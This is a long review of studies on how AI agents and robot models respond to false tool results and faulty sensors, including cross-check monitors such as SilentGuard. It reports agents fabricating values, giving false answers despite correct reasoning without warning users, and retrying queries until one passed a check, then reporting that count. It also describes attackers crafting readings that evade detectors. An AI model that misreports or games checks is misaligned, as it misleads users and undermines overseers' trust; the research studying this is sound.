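A low share of correct flags is acceptable if each false alarm does little harm. If one result in 100 is faulty, this detector flags about 15 in every 100. An agent could fetch all 15 again by another route and lose only time, but pilots could not tolerate an autopilot that disconnected that often. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) suggests using monitors of this kind to decide which of an agent's runs a person should review first. Its own monitor is set to flag up to 10 percent of successful runs. At that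 limit, if 1 percent of runs failed and the monitor caught every failure, only 9 percent of its flags would be correct.

Checking the flagged results again also helps. If the second test has the same two rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, 26 percent of the results that fail both tests are faulty, up from 6 percent after one test. However, only 68 percent of the faulty results fail both tests. If the second test repeats the first test's mistakes, it adds no information.

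### Faults that fit every check

There are some faults that no comparison can detect. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved for linear systems that a fault is undetectable exactly when some normal condition would have produced the same readings. If the robot's camera, wheel sensor and accelerometer all give 30 metres when it has travelled 25, the readings are the same as those of a healthy robot that has travelled 30, so better software would not help.

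Ordinary faults seldom produce false readings that agree with each other unless the faults have a common cause, as they did on Aeroperú 603, but an attacker can produce such readings deliberately. Xiao and Weng describe an attacker who works out how every reading on a power grid would change if the grid were in a different state, and adds exactly those changes. The false readings obey the laws of physics, so the residual stays as small as before. An attacker can also keep the error below the threshold, for example by adding 9 knots when the check tolerates 10.

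Checks that follow a system over time are harder to fool, because false readings must then fit the laws of motion at every moment. Operators can also inject a test signal and see whether the readings respond, which exposes an attacker who is replaying old readings. But Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows the system well enough can still construct an undetectable attack, even without knowing the signal. Test signals are still useful against ordinary faults such as a frozen vane, because a vane stuck in ice can't move in response.

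Databases have the same problem. If one has lost a tenth of its records, every total it returns may still match the sum of its parts, and every record it lists may be genuine. An agent could run any number of queries without finding a contradiction. To detect the missing records, it would need a figure from another source, such as a count that the data's owner published before the loss.

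## Experiments on whether AI agents notice false tool results

If a database has lost some of its records, an agent may see no sign that anything is missing. Other false results contain a clue, such as a fuel level higher than the tank can hold, or a wrong answer to a sum the model could have done itself. *Tools Fail* (Sun et al., 2024) tested whether language models notice such clues. According to Kraishan, models given a deliberately faulty calculator often accepted wrong answers that came without an error message.

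### Error messages and wrong values

Kraishan tested whether agents notice false tool results during longer jobs, such as booking travel or managing files. Six models worked through 24 tasks, for a total of 1,920 trials. In most trials, Kraishan set one tool call to go wrong, with a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a corrupted value, and every later call worked normally. The other trials had no fault. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

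Another language model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then read the tool's result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result, with no fault | 26.8% |

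The bottom row matters because some agents would have complained whatever the tool returned. If they complained about corrupted values at that same rate regardless of the content, the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in

$$\frac{58.8-26.8}{100-26.8}\approx 44\%$$

of the remaining trials. The same calculation gives 88 percent for explicit errors.

The agents noticed each of the three loud faults in 91 or 92 percent of trials, even though the faults required different responses. Timing doesn't explain the gap either, since timeouts and corrupted values both typically occurred at the second step. The agents were mostly reacting to the error message, like the pilots near Baltimore who waited for a failure flag.

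Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, found the same gap in e-commerce. They took nine workflows from a company's own platform, replayed a recorded run of each up to a chosen point, changed one value, and had ten models continue from there. Every model thus received the same false value at the same point, whereas each of Kraishan's agents reached the fault through its own sequence of steps. The models noticed between 20.8 and 33.6 percent of the silent errors, and between 46.8 and 59.4 percent of explicit failures at the same points. These rates are lower partly because the test was stricter, requiring a model to name the anomaly and act on it.

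In one case, GLM-5.2 had to decide whether a user was more interested in finance or pets. The user had spent a long time on an article about stocks, but the altered record put the article under "Pet" and "Cat". The model then looked up summaries of videos the user had watched, which covered comedy and daily life and mentioned neither finance nor pets. It treated the lack of finance videos as evidence that the user preferred pets, and recommended cat food and litter.

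The models most often missed categories that had become too broad or too narrow. They caught only 10 percent of these errors, compared with 34 percent of numbers shifted into a neighbouring range. Noticing that a category such as "Pet" is wrong requires comparing it with everything else known about the user.

### When a false value changes the outcome

Failing to notice a false value doesn't always do harm. Kraishan also measured *recovery*, which is how often the agent left the files, bookings and accounts in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Because models vary from one run to the next, two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 percent of the time. After a corrupted value the figure was 60.4 percent, within the normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9 percent.

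This result is a reason for caution about comparing agents with aircraft. Birgenair's autopilot acted on the false airspeed continuously, but an agent may read a wrong number once and never use it again. But the measure misses some harm. An agent that tells a user the wrong account balance counts as having recovered, because the account itself is unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues chose values that later steps would use, and wrote each task so that the answer depended on them. The models completed 72 to 83 percent of the tasks when the values were correct. They completed 28 to 40 percent when one value was false and nothing flagged the error, and 51 to 56 percent when an explicit failure left them without the value.

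The drop in mathematics is similar but smaller. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 problems and calculation tools, and corrupted at most one result per problem. With no added check, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 100 percent correct to 72.4 percent (21 of 29 problems), and Claude Sonnet 5 from 100 to 81.5 percent (22 of 27). The models could have solved most of these problems without a tool, and the fault disappeared if they repeated the call. Accuracy would probably fall further with harder problems or a persistent fault.

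Noticing an error often didn't lead to a repair. In the e-commerce study, models that noticed a silent error completed 66 percent of the tasks when they retried the tool that had produced it, and 39 percent when they didn't. One agent obtained the correct start and end times of a live stream and used them for several steps, but then replaced them with a ten-minute window of its own and gave the wrong answer.

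### Adoption and override

What an agent finally tells the user is easier to measure than what it noticed. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools and planted false content in the results:

- For web search, the models answered 418 factual questions. The researchers edited the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, as Germany's current one.
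- For summaries, the models asked a *sub-agent*, a second language model that works on request, to summarize documents. One of its main claims was false.
- For arithmetic, the models ran code on 300 problems. Every number in the output was wrong by a factor of up to two, and about half also had the wrong sign.

The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer used the false content, out of the runs in which the agent received it. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on only the questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

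| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A high adoption rate doesn't prove bad judgement. People give models a search tool to supply information the models lack, and a model with no other source can do little but report what the search returns. Aeroperú's pilots were in a similar position when they looked at their altimeters.

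Override is closer to Birgenair, where the crew had a correct airspeed reading as well as the false one. A model that can answer the question unaided also has a correct second source, but in these runs it accepted the tool's false result instead. With search, this happened more than half the time.

Preferring the search result can still be reasonable, because a model's memory is out of date on many subjects. Models should rely more on memory for facts that never change, but the override rate on those questions was 54 percent, about the same as for facts that change quickly. All 14 models had learned that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading the edited search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that had flown on a rocket without reaching orbit.

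The search test was also harsh in that the editing removed the correct answer from the results, so a second search would have confirmed the false one. On the real web, a false page usually appears alongside correct ones, so an agent that reads several pages has a better chance of noticing the error.

The models could check arithmetic results by redoing the calculation themselves, and they seem to have caught the most obvious errors. They accepted 56 percent of wrong results with the right sign and 15 percent of those with the wrong sign. They were also much better at rejecting false sums than false logarithms. An agent could have exposed the fault by testing the tool on a sum it already knew, such as 2 + 2, but running the same code again would have repeated the error.

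One comparison suggests that much of the problem lies in how models treat tools. When Yang and colleagues presented the same wrong numbers to six of the models as a remark from the user instead of a tool result, adoption fell from 40.2 percent to 1.8 percent. The models were therefore able to reject the numbers. But the two conditions also differed in other ways. The prompt for the tool version told the models to use the tool, which may explain some of the adoption in the arithmetic test. The search prompt only said that a tool was available, so that explanation doesn't apply to the search test.

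### Correct reasoning, wrong answer

Some models worked out the correct value and then gave the wrong one. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two Qwen3 models in arithmetic runs that ended with a false answer. The smaller model's reasoning contained the correct value in 259 of 355 such runs, and the larger model's in 111 of 173. In the final answers, the smaller model never warned the user that the tool might be wrong, and the larger did so 12 times.

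These percentages cover only the runs that went wrong, so they don't show how often this kind of reasoning leads to a false answer. The same models rejected many other false results. The other four models in this part of the study came from OpenAI and Google, which release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and those summaries mentioned the correct value much less often. The models may have had fewer doubts, or the summaries may have omitted those doubts.

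Both 757 captains likewise said something correct about their instruments but kept relying on the false readings. This failure is harder for other people to see in an AI agent, because users often read only the final answer. Across the search and arithmetic tests, 4.2 percent of the answers that contained false content came with a warning. One model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, produced most of these warnings, and without it the share was 1.5 percent.

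### Partial data

A result can also be false because some of it is missing. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and planted nine types of fault in 2,100 runs. They sorted the final answers into correct answers, honest failures and *fabrications*, in which the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Fabrication ranged from 5.5 percent of runs for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

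The type of fault affected the agents' behavior more than the choice of model did. When the system refused permission to read a file, agents honestly reported failure in 78 percent of runs and fabricated in 15 percent. When a tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated in 38 percent. That figure is probably too low, because in about a quarter of the runs with this fault, the tool's output had nothing to cut, so the fault changed nothing.

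"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these answers. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half the rows. The agent added those rows correctly and invented nothing, but it wrongly assumed that it had all of them, which it could have checked by counting.

To test whether the content of the result caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault at the same point in each task and changed only what the tool returned. Fabrication occurred in 35.2 percent of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8 percent with an empty result and 16.0 percent with a refusal. This is good evidence that a plausible false result is more dangerous than an obvious failure.

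### Would stronger or more deliberate models solve this?

Some better models make fewer of these mistakes, but they still make many. In the e-commerce study, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 53 percent of its normal performance, the largest share of any model. Closed models averaged 52 percent, against 39 percent for models with public weights. Yang and colleagues also put 90 of the search questions to four leading models, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. These models adopted the false answer in 49 to 59 percent of the runs in which they received it. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they did so in 33 to 40 percent. Each model answered each question only once, so the differences among the four mean little, but all four clearly had the problem. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

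A model's skill at a task is a poor guide to whether it will resist false tool results. GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.7-flash both solved about 94 percent of the arithmetic problems without a tool. With the corrupted tool, GPT-5.4-nano gave up its correct answers 60 percent of the time and Gemini-3.7-flash 7 percent. A model that resists false results from one tool may also not resist them from another. Muse-Glimmer-30B had an override rate of 5 percent with code and 59 percent with search.

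The evidence on whether deliberation helps is more mixed. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more chance to question a result. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models adopted fewer plausible false results with all three tools. In search, the adoption rate fell from 82 to 63 percent for the smaller model and from 76 to 58 percent for the larger. Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out any reasoning. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent because some agents gave a false answer when they would otherwise have reported a failure.

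Kraishan found the opposite effect on noticing, with reasoning models treating a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. The drop in noticing was largest for Qwen3, the family that had benefited from reasoning in the other study, so a difference between model families can't explain why the two studies disagree.

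Yang and colleagues looked at the final answer, while Kraishan's judge looked at what the agent wrote after the faulty result. An agent that noticed the fault but wrote nothing about it therefore counted as not noticing. A reasoning model might change course without comment, which would fit the higher rate of changed actions. Kraishan's figure also combines loud and silent faults, and about 70 percent of the faulty trials had loud ones, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes silent faults harder to notice.

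The tasks differed too. With extra thought, a model can recall a historical fact or redo a multiplication and compare its answer with the tool's result. It can't work out an account balance or the contents of a folder that way. This suggests that deliberation helps most when the model has a second source. When the tool is the only source, a more careful model may notice an impossible value, but it can't tell a plausible wrong balance from the right one.

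### Planted faults and model judges

Researchers planted the faults in all of these experiments, and their choice of faults strongly affects the results. When Yang and colleagues replaced the plausible wrong answer in the search results with the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, adoption of the wrong answer fell from 68.0 to 12.6 percent. A figure such as "agents notice 59 percent of false values" therefore depends on which false values were planted as much as on the agents. Nobody has shown that planted errors resemble those that real services produce.

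Most of the studies also used few tasks. Kraishan ran almost 400 trials with a corrupted value, but they came from the same 24 tasks, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of noticing runs from 46 to 71 percent. Agents still noticed silent faults clearly less often than loud ones.

Language models did much of the scoring, and they were more reliable on final answers than on behaviour. In a sample of 200 search runs, the judge used by Yang and colleagues agreed with most human reviewers on adoption in 98.5 percent of cases. Kraishan's judge agreed with a person on noticing in 86 percent. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Their labels matched people's on noticing in 87 of 100 runs, but on task success in only 76. People accepted 89 of the answers and the model judge only 69, so the success rates in the e-commerce study may be too low. The arithmetic results don't have this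 problem, because an ordinary program compared the numbers.

Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In the fabrication study, two judges agreed on 67 percent of runs when they classified an agent's behaviour and on 94 percent when they compared its final answer with the known correct one. Both judges were Claude models, and models from the same company tend to share mistakes. Comparing against a known answer makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

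## Experiments on robots and vehicles with one faulty sensor

An AI agent may use a false number only once, but a robot arm uses its camera images several times a second to guide its movements, so a false image keeps affecting them for as long as the fault lasts. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a loud camera fault with a silent one in two vision-language-action models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T.

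### A black image and a frozen one

Most of the trials used LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. One camera showed the whole workspace, and another was mounted on the wrist, next to the gripper. In each trial, one camera failed and the other kept working. In a blackout, the model received an all-black image. In a freeze, it kept receiving the image captured when the fault began. Neither fault came with an error message, so a blackout was obvious only because the black image clearly wasn't a picture of the workspace.

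Suh and colleagues also trained two versions of each model, one with proprioception and one without. In these simulations, proprioception meant the gripper's position and orientation and how far its fingers were open. The table shows the share of tasks completed when the fault was present from the start, based on 450 trials per condition.

| Camera input | π0.5 | π0.5 without proprioception | GR00T | GR00T without proprioception |
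|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.1% | 94.4% | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 9.1% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 0.2% | 9.3% | 5.1% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 1.8% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Freezing the scene camera lowered success rates much more than blacking it out did. With the wrist camera, both faults were so harmful that success rates were nearly the same.

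Other robot models also fail more often when conditions change during a task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of them in *LIBERO-MAX* with sudden changes such as a moved object, a shifted camera or sensor noise. Success rates fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, and one model's success rate fell from 43.4 percent to 0.3 percent under sensor noise.

### Why the frozen image was more dangerous

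The movements of the arm show a difference that the success rates hide. These figures are for π0.5 with proprioception and a wrist camera that failed at the start, over 150 trials per condition:

| What happened | Normal | Wrist camera black | Wrist camera frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Pressed with over 100 newtons for a quarter of a second | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
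| Drove a joint past its speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

A frozen image is correct at first, so for the first 20 steps, about one second, the movement commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as in a normal run. Their median cosine similarity was at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Between steps 50 and 79, the median similarity fell to −0.10 for π0.5 and 0.07 for GR00T. With a black wrist image, it was still about 0.75 for both models.

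The likely reason is a broken feedback loop. As the gripper approaches a cup, the wrist camera normally shows the cup getting closer, and the model adjusts. In a frozen image, the cup stays the same distance away however far the arm moves, so the model keeps commanding the arm to approach. Birgenair's autopilot kept raising the nose for a similar reason. The failure itself also causes some of the fall in similarity, because an arm in the wrong place needs different commands from one in the right place.

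A silent fault sometimes did less harm than an obvious one. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, the versions without proprioception dropped the object in 29 percent (π0.5) and 43 percent (GR00T) of trials with a black image, but in only 7 percent with a frozen one. A frozen image that shows an object in the gripper stays roughly accurate while the robot holds the object. With proprioception, drops were rare under both faults, and the difference could have been due to chance.

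### Proprioception as an input, not a check

When the scene camera froze, the robot had the information to detect the fault, because the image showed the arm in its starting position while proprioception showed that the gripper had moved. Yet proprioception added only 4 to 6 percentage points to the success rate under scene freezing, compared with 17 to 20 under scene blackout. On the set of tasks that Suh and colleagues examined most closely, the gains were 1.4 and 6.6 points under freezing, and 10.6 and 12.0 under blackout.

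This suggests that the models used proprioception to fill in missing information but did little to check the image against it. Nothing obvious in their training would have taught them to do this, because the images and gripper readings in the demonstrations always matched. With a frozen wrist camera, π0.5 even spent more time touching other objects when it had proprioception (19.5 percent) than when it didn't (12.6 percent).

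Suh and colleagues also gave the models two conflicting camera images, one current and one from ten frames earlier, and recorded which image the next command followed. Each camera supplied the old image in half of the tests, so a model that always followed the current image would have followed each camera 50 percent of the time. Early in a task, GR00T followed the wrist camera 88.5 percent of the time. It must therefore have followed the wrist camera in at least 77 percent of the tests where the wrist image was old, even if it also did so in every test where the wrist image was current.

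Marking an image as outdated may not be enough either. In a small test without proprioception, Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 with some outdated images and a signal that marked them. With a frozen wrist camera, it completed 5 of 50 tasks, compared with 1 of 50 without the signal, a difference that could easily be chance. A robot that detects that its wrist camera has failed still needs another way to find the object. When the researchers hid the objects from the wrist camera, success fell below 3 percent, although the scene camera still showed them.

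### Ten trials on a real arm

π0.5 had to put a block in a bowl using a WidowX, a small research arm. It succeeded in all ten trials with normal images, nine when the scene image was black, five when the scene image was frozen, and none when the wrist-camera image was either black or frozen.

The order matches the simulations, but ten trials are too few to establish the gap between nine and five. If the two faults were equally harmful, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in seven. The effect of proprioception is clearer, because the version without it failed all ten trials under each scene-camera fault. On this arm, proprioception helped substantially even with a frozen image, more than the simulations suggested.

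The robot also didn't always move safely when it completed the task. In two of the nine successful blackout trials, its arm touched something it shouldn't have.

### Training the model to cope

If a robot can learn to work with a bad camera, its designers may not need a separate fault monitor. A learned response has no alarm threshold to set, cannot stop a healthy robot by mistake, and may let the robot finish its work. Suh and colleagues tested this by blacking out camera images in a fifth of π0.5's training examples. The table gives success on one set of tasks, with proprioception.

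| Black images in training | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 2.7% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera | 94.0% | 53.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera | 16.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 30.0% |
| Either camera | 85.7% | 12.7% | 68.3% | 8.7% |

Training with the scene camera's images blacked out restored normal performance when that camera went black. It also helped considerably when the camera froze, a fault the training had not included. This is the best evidence for the learned approach. But the training helped only with faults in the camera that the researchers had blacked out. An engineer can't know in advance which camera will freeze, and when the researchers divided the black images between both cameras, success under freezing stayed below 13 percent.

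Training also sometimes reduced one danger but increased another. When the robot had no proprioception and its wrist image froze, training on black wrist images reduced the time that a joint spent above its speed limit from 2.9 to 0.4 percent. But contact with other objects rose from 5.9 to 10.0 percent of the time, and the robot completed none of its 150 tasks.

In *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied cameras that stop sending images and are marked as missing. Their method trains models with missing views and, during a task, sometimes replaces a missing view with a computer-generated prediction. When an older GR00T model lost its wrist camera 30 percent of the way through a pick-and-place task, the method raised its success rate from 16 to 42 percent in scenes it could normally complete. For π0.5, the rate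 fell from 6 to 3 percent. On a real robot, with ten trials per task and condition, the method beat the original GR00T model in every test with missing cameras.

This method also cross-checks its predictions. When the scene view is missing, the program that predicts it also predicts the wrist view, which is still available. If the predicted and real wrist images differ too much, the robot stops using the predictions for the rest of the task.

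Another approach is to repair the image before the model receives it. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) covered half of each image with black horizontal lines, and π0.5's success fell from 90 to 2 percent. A restoration program raised it to 87 percent. On images with random noise, however, the program lowered success from 87 to 79 percent, and it reduced a smaller model's success on clean images from 58 to 47 percent in one set of tasks. The researchers suggest running the program only after something has detected a corrupted image, so the system would still need a monitor.

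A model can also adapt during the task. Robot models usually plan a series of movements, carry out some of them and then plan again. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, used the unexecuted part of the previous plan as a guide. If the picture suddenly blurs, that part was still planned from clear images, so the program adjusts the model towards it. The average success rate under five kinds of blur and fog rose from 43.9 to 53.2 percent for one model and from 58.7 to 66.0 percent for another. On a real arm, a score for partial progress rose from 0.49 to 0.61.

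Restoration and adaptation are suited to images that look damaged. A frozen image looks clean, so a restoration program has nothing to repair. Lee and colleagues' program starts adapting when the image changes sharply from one plan to the next, but a frozen image does not change.

### False joint readings

These approaches mostly assume that the camera is faulty and proprioception is correct. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *PredVLA*, corrupted each in turn. Their small robot model predicts its camera and joint-sensor readings and uses the prediction errors to correct its internal state. The researchers replaced some recent observations with real ones from an unrelated trial, so each false value was plausible by itself.

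Replacing half of the images changed success by less than five points on all three sets of tasks. Replacing only a quarter of the joint readings lowered success by 5.7 and 4.4 points on two of the sets and by 49.7 points on the third, in which the robot had to handle different objects. Switching off all correction from cameras and joints lowered success on that third set by only about 12 points, so for this model some false joint readings were much worse than no sensor feedback.

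The result comes from one unusual design in simulation, and larger models may respond differently. But it is a reason not to treat proprioception as the trusted reference for every other sensor. If the joint readings conflict with the camera images, a monitor has detected a fault but still has to identify which sensor is faulty.

### Joints that moved and an image that didn't

The simplest check for a frozen camera would compare the robot's movement with the movement in the image. The expected change is easy to calculate. If the gripper moves sideways by a distance $d$ at a distance $Z$ from the camera, its image shifts by

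$$\text{shift}=\frac{f\,d}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. A camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view has a focal length of about 554 pixels. A gripper one metre away that moves 5 centimetres should therefore shift by about 28 pixels. If nothing in the image has moved, either the image is old or the joint readings are false.

The closest test is in *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor for π0, an earlier model than π0.5. The monitor uses the joint readings and planned movements to work out where the gripper should appear and how it should move in each image, and compares this with what the image shows. It also checks for old timestamps and repeated images, and stops the robot if it can't get a fresh view.

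Yu and colleagues froze both cameras together in 2,000 simulated trials. The two cameras could have looked consistent with each other, so comparing them might not have revealed the fault, much like comparing Aeroperú's altimeters. The monitor stopped the robot every time, after an average of two more movement commands. Without the stopping step, the robot carried out about 259 more. When there was no fault, the success rate was 93.8 percent with the monitor and 93.0 percent without it, so false alarms can't have ruined many tasks. Yu and colleagues didn't report a separate false-alarm rate.

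Yu and colleagues also didn't test the comparison between joints and image by itself, so its contribution to this result is unknown. Checking for repeated images may account for much of the result. In the frozen trials, a simpler program that used only timestamps and repeated images held the robot still at 97 percent of the points where it was due to plan its next movements. The researchers still counted all of these trials as failures because the program never formally ended the task.

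When the images were only three frames late, the simpler program kept the robot waiting and completed no tasks, while π0 completed 76 percent with no monitor and 86 percent with the full monitor. A late image can still be useful if the robot can work out how late it is, so stopping at every old image means failing many tasks the robot could have completed.

Suh and colleagues used a program that looked for images that were completely black or identical to the previous one. Instead of stopping the robot, it replaced the model's internal representation of a bad image with an average taken from normal images. With a frozen scene camera, the replacement raised π0.5's success rate from 6 to 68 percent, more than blackout training had achieved. With a black scene camera, it raised success from 23 to 65 percent, but the share of trials in which the robot disturbed other objects doubled from 6.7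 to 13.3 percent. Suh and colleagues suggest that the black image had made the robot move less, while the model may have acted on the average as if it were a valid view. When the wrist camera failed around the moment of grasping, the replacement reduced success whether the image was black or frozen.

Looking for exact repeats works only if the bad images are identical. An attacker could replay a moving recording from an earlier task, which would contain no repeats. Comparing the images with the joint readings could expose the recording, unless the attacker also replayed the matching joint readings.

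### Cameras, lidar and radar in cars

Many driving systems combine camera images with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes faults injected into both sensors of Apollo, Baidu's open driving software. Darkening the camera image led to an average of 0.4 safety violations, while adding random noise to the lidar data led to 41.1. Rain on both sensors led to 38.7. The working camera evidently did little to limit the violations caused by noisy lidar data. Like the robot models with proprioception, the software apparently didn't use its second source of information effectively to reject the bad one.

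Counts of violations measure how harmful a fault is, but not how reliably a monitor could catch it or how often the monitor would raise a false alarm. If a monitor compared camera and lidar ten times a second, one false alarm in 10,000 comparisons would produce three or four false alarms an hour, which would be intolerable if the car braked each time.

Faults can also combine. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of camera, lidar and radar faults with software for simulating them, includes cases in which one fault makes another worse. A cracked lens lets in moisture, and the crack and condensation together scatter and bend the light. Timing errors combined with delayed radar echoes can make one object appear as two. Tests that inject one fault at a time, as most of the robot experiments did, would miss these combinations.

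## Experiments on cross-checks built for AI agents

A robot's joint readings and camera images describe the same movement, so a monitor can compare them. An AI agent that queries a database for the number of records matching a filter gets a single number and has nothing to compare it with. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a program that provides a comparison by sending the same database extra queries whose answers have to add up.

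### A sum that has to hold

Suppose a catalogue describes 400 laboratory samples. Condition A might be "the sample is a tumour" and condition B "the sample is from batch 1". Every record that matches A either matches B or doesn't, so

$$N(A \text{ and } B)+N(A \text{ and not } B)=N(A)$$

where $N$ is the count that the service returns. If 250 records match A and 60 of those also match B, the other 190 match A but not B, and the sum is 250. If the service ignores B, perhaps because the agent has misnamed the filter, both queries on the left return 250. They add up to 500, and the check fails.

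The table shows what happens with other faults, if 100 records in the whole catalogue match B.

| What the service does | A and B | A and not B | A | Does the sum hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 60 | 190 | 250 | Yes |
| Ignores B | 250 | 250 | 250 | No |
| Treats "and" as "or" | 290 | 360 | 250 | No |
| Adds one to every count | 61 | 191 | 251 | No |
| Never returns more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No |
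| Ignores "not" | 60 | 60 | 250 | No, although 60 is correct |
| Matches B too loosely | 75 | 175 | 250 | Yes, although 75 is wrong |

A service that matches too loosely might count batch 10 when the agent asks for batch 1. Fifteen records then move from the non-matches to the matches, and the total stays the same. A working service whose catalogue held 75 matches would return the same three numbers, so no calculation with them can expose the fault.

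The service could ignore any condition in a query, so SilentGuard repeats the test for each one, which takes two extra queries per condition. Dip and colleagues ran the test on six faults like those in the table, without a language model, and it caught every wrong count. Testing only the last condition let wrong counts through in 8.8 percent of cases.

The two counts also add up to the total only if every record has a value for B. If 20 of the 250 records have no batch number, a correct service may return 60 and 170, and the check then rejects a correct answer. A third query for records with no batch number would fix this, but SilentGuard doesn't send one.

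### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues gave seven open-weight models 36 counting tasks in a simulated catalogue. The service returned a count without the records, and each fault repeated on every call. Without a guard, the models gave a wrong count in 74.0 percent of the runs with a fault.

The researchers first tested whether a second language model could catch the errors. They gave this judge either only the request and the reply, or also the results of the extra queries. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or an instruction to the harness to block the count. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

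| What the judge saw | Advice to the agent | Harness blocked the count |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Extra queries as well | 71.2% | 6.1% |

The power to block was almost useless without the extra queries, because a wrong count looks just like a right one. The queries gave the judge good evidence, but passing it to the agents as advice was no more effective. They still reported the suspect count in 77.4 percent of the runs that the judge flagged.

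They hadn't simply overlooked the problem. After a warning based on the count check, the agents' stated confidence averaged 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40 percent of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. One reason they still gave a number may be that nobody had told them they could decline. The next comparison therefore added a short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined". These are the shares of wrong answers, including those of three OpenAI models tested later:

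| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning, may abstain | Value withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, average | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Permission to abstain, combined with the extra queries, greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the effect varied by model. Among the open models, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0 to 59 percent. Permission without the extra queries had no effect, and 73.3 percent of answers were still wrong.

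In the last column, the harness made the decision. If a count failed the check, the harness repeated the query once. If the new count also failed, the harness removed the number and told the agent to try a different query or say that the count couldn't be determined. It rejected any final answer that hadn't passed the check, and after two rejections it answered "cannot be determined" itself.

The 1.7 percent is partly a result of this design, because the harness won't accept a count that has failed. The more informative results are that warnings did little for most models and that withholding didn't reduce accuracy when the service worked. The open models answered 84.9 percent of fault-free tasks correctly with and without SilentGuard.

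Hiding the failed count also reduced wrong answers. In a version that rejected unchecked answers but left that count visible, wrong answers rose to 8.8 percent for the open models and 33.9 percent for the OpenAI models. In about half of the open models' errors, the agent had tried other queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

The model can also run the check itself. When the OpenAI models did this, they gave wrong answers in only 4.5 percent of faulted runs, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1 to 20.4 percent, probably because they refused most of those tasks. With SilentGuard, accuracy on fault-free tasks was 98.1 percent. The main tests of these three models ran inside Genentech, the biotechnology company where the project began, and the company hasn't released the logs.

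### Abstaining or repairing

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by not answering. Under the original faults, correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. Most of this loss probably came from the fault in which the service ignored "not". The tasks didn't use "not", so the agents' counts were right and only the checking queries went wrong.

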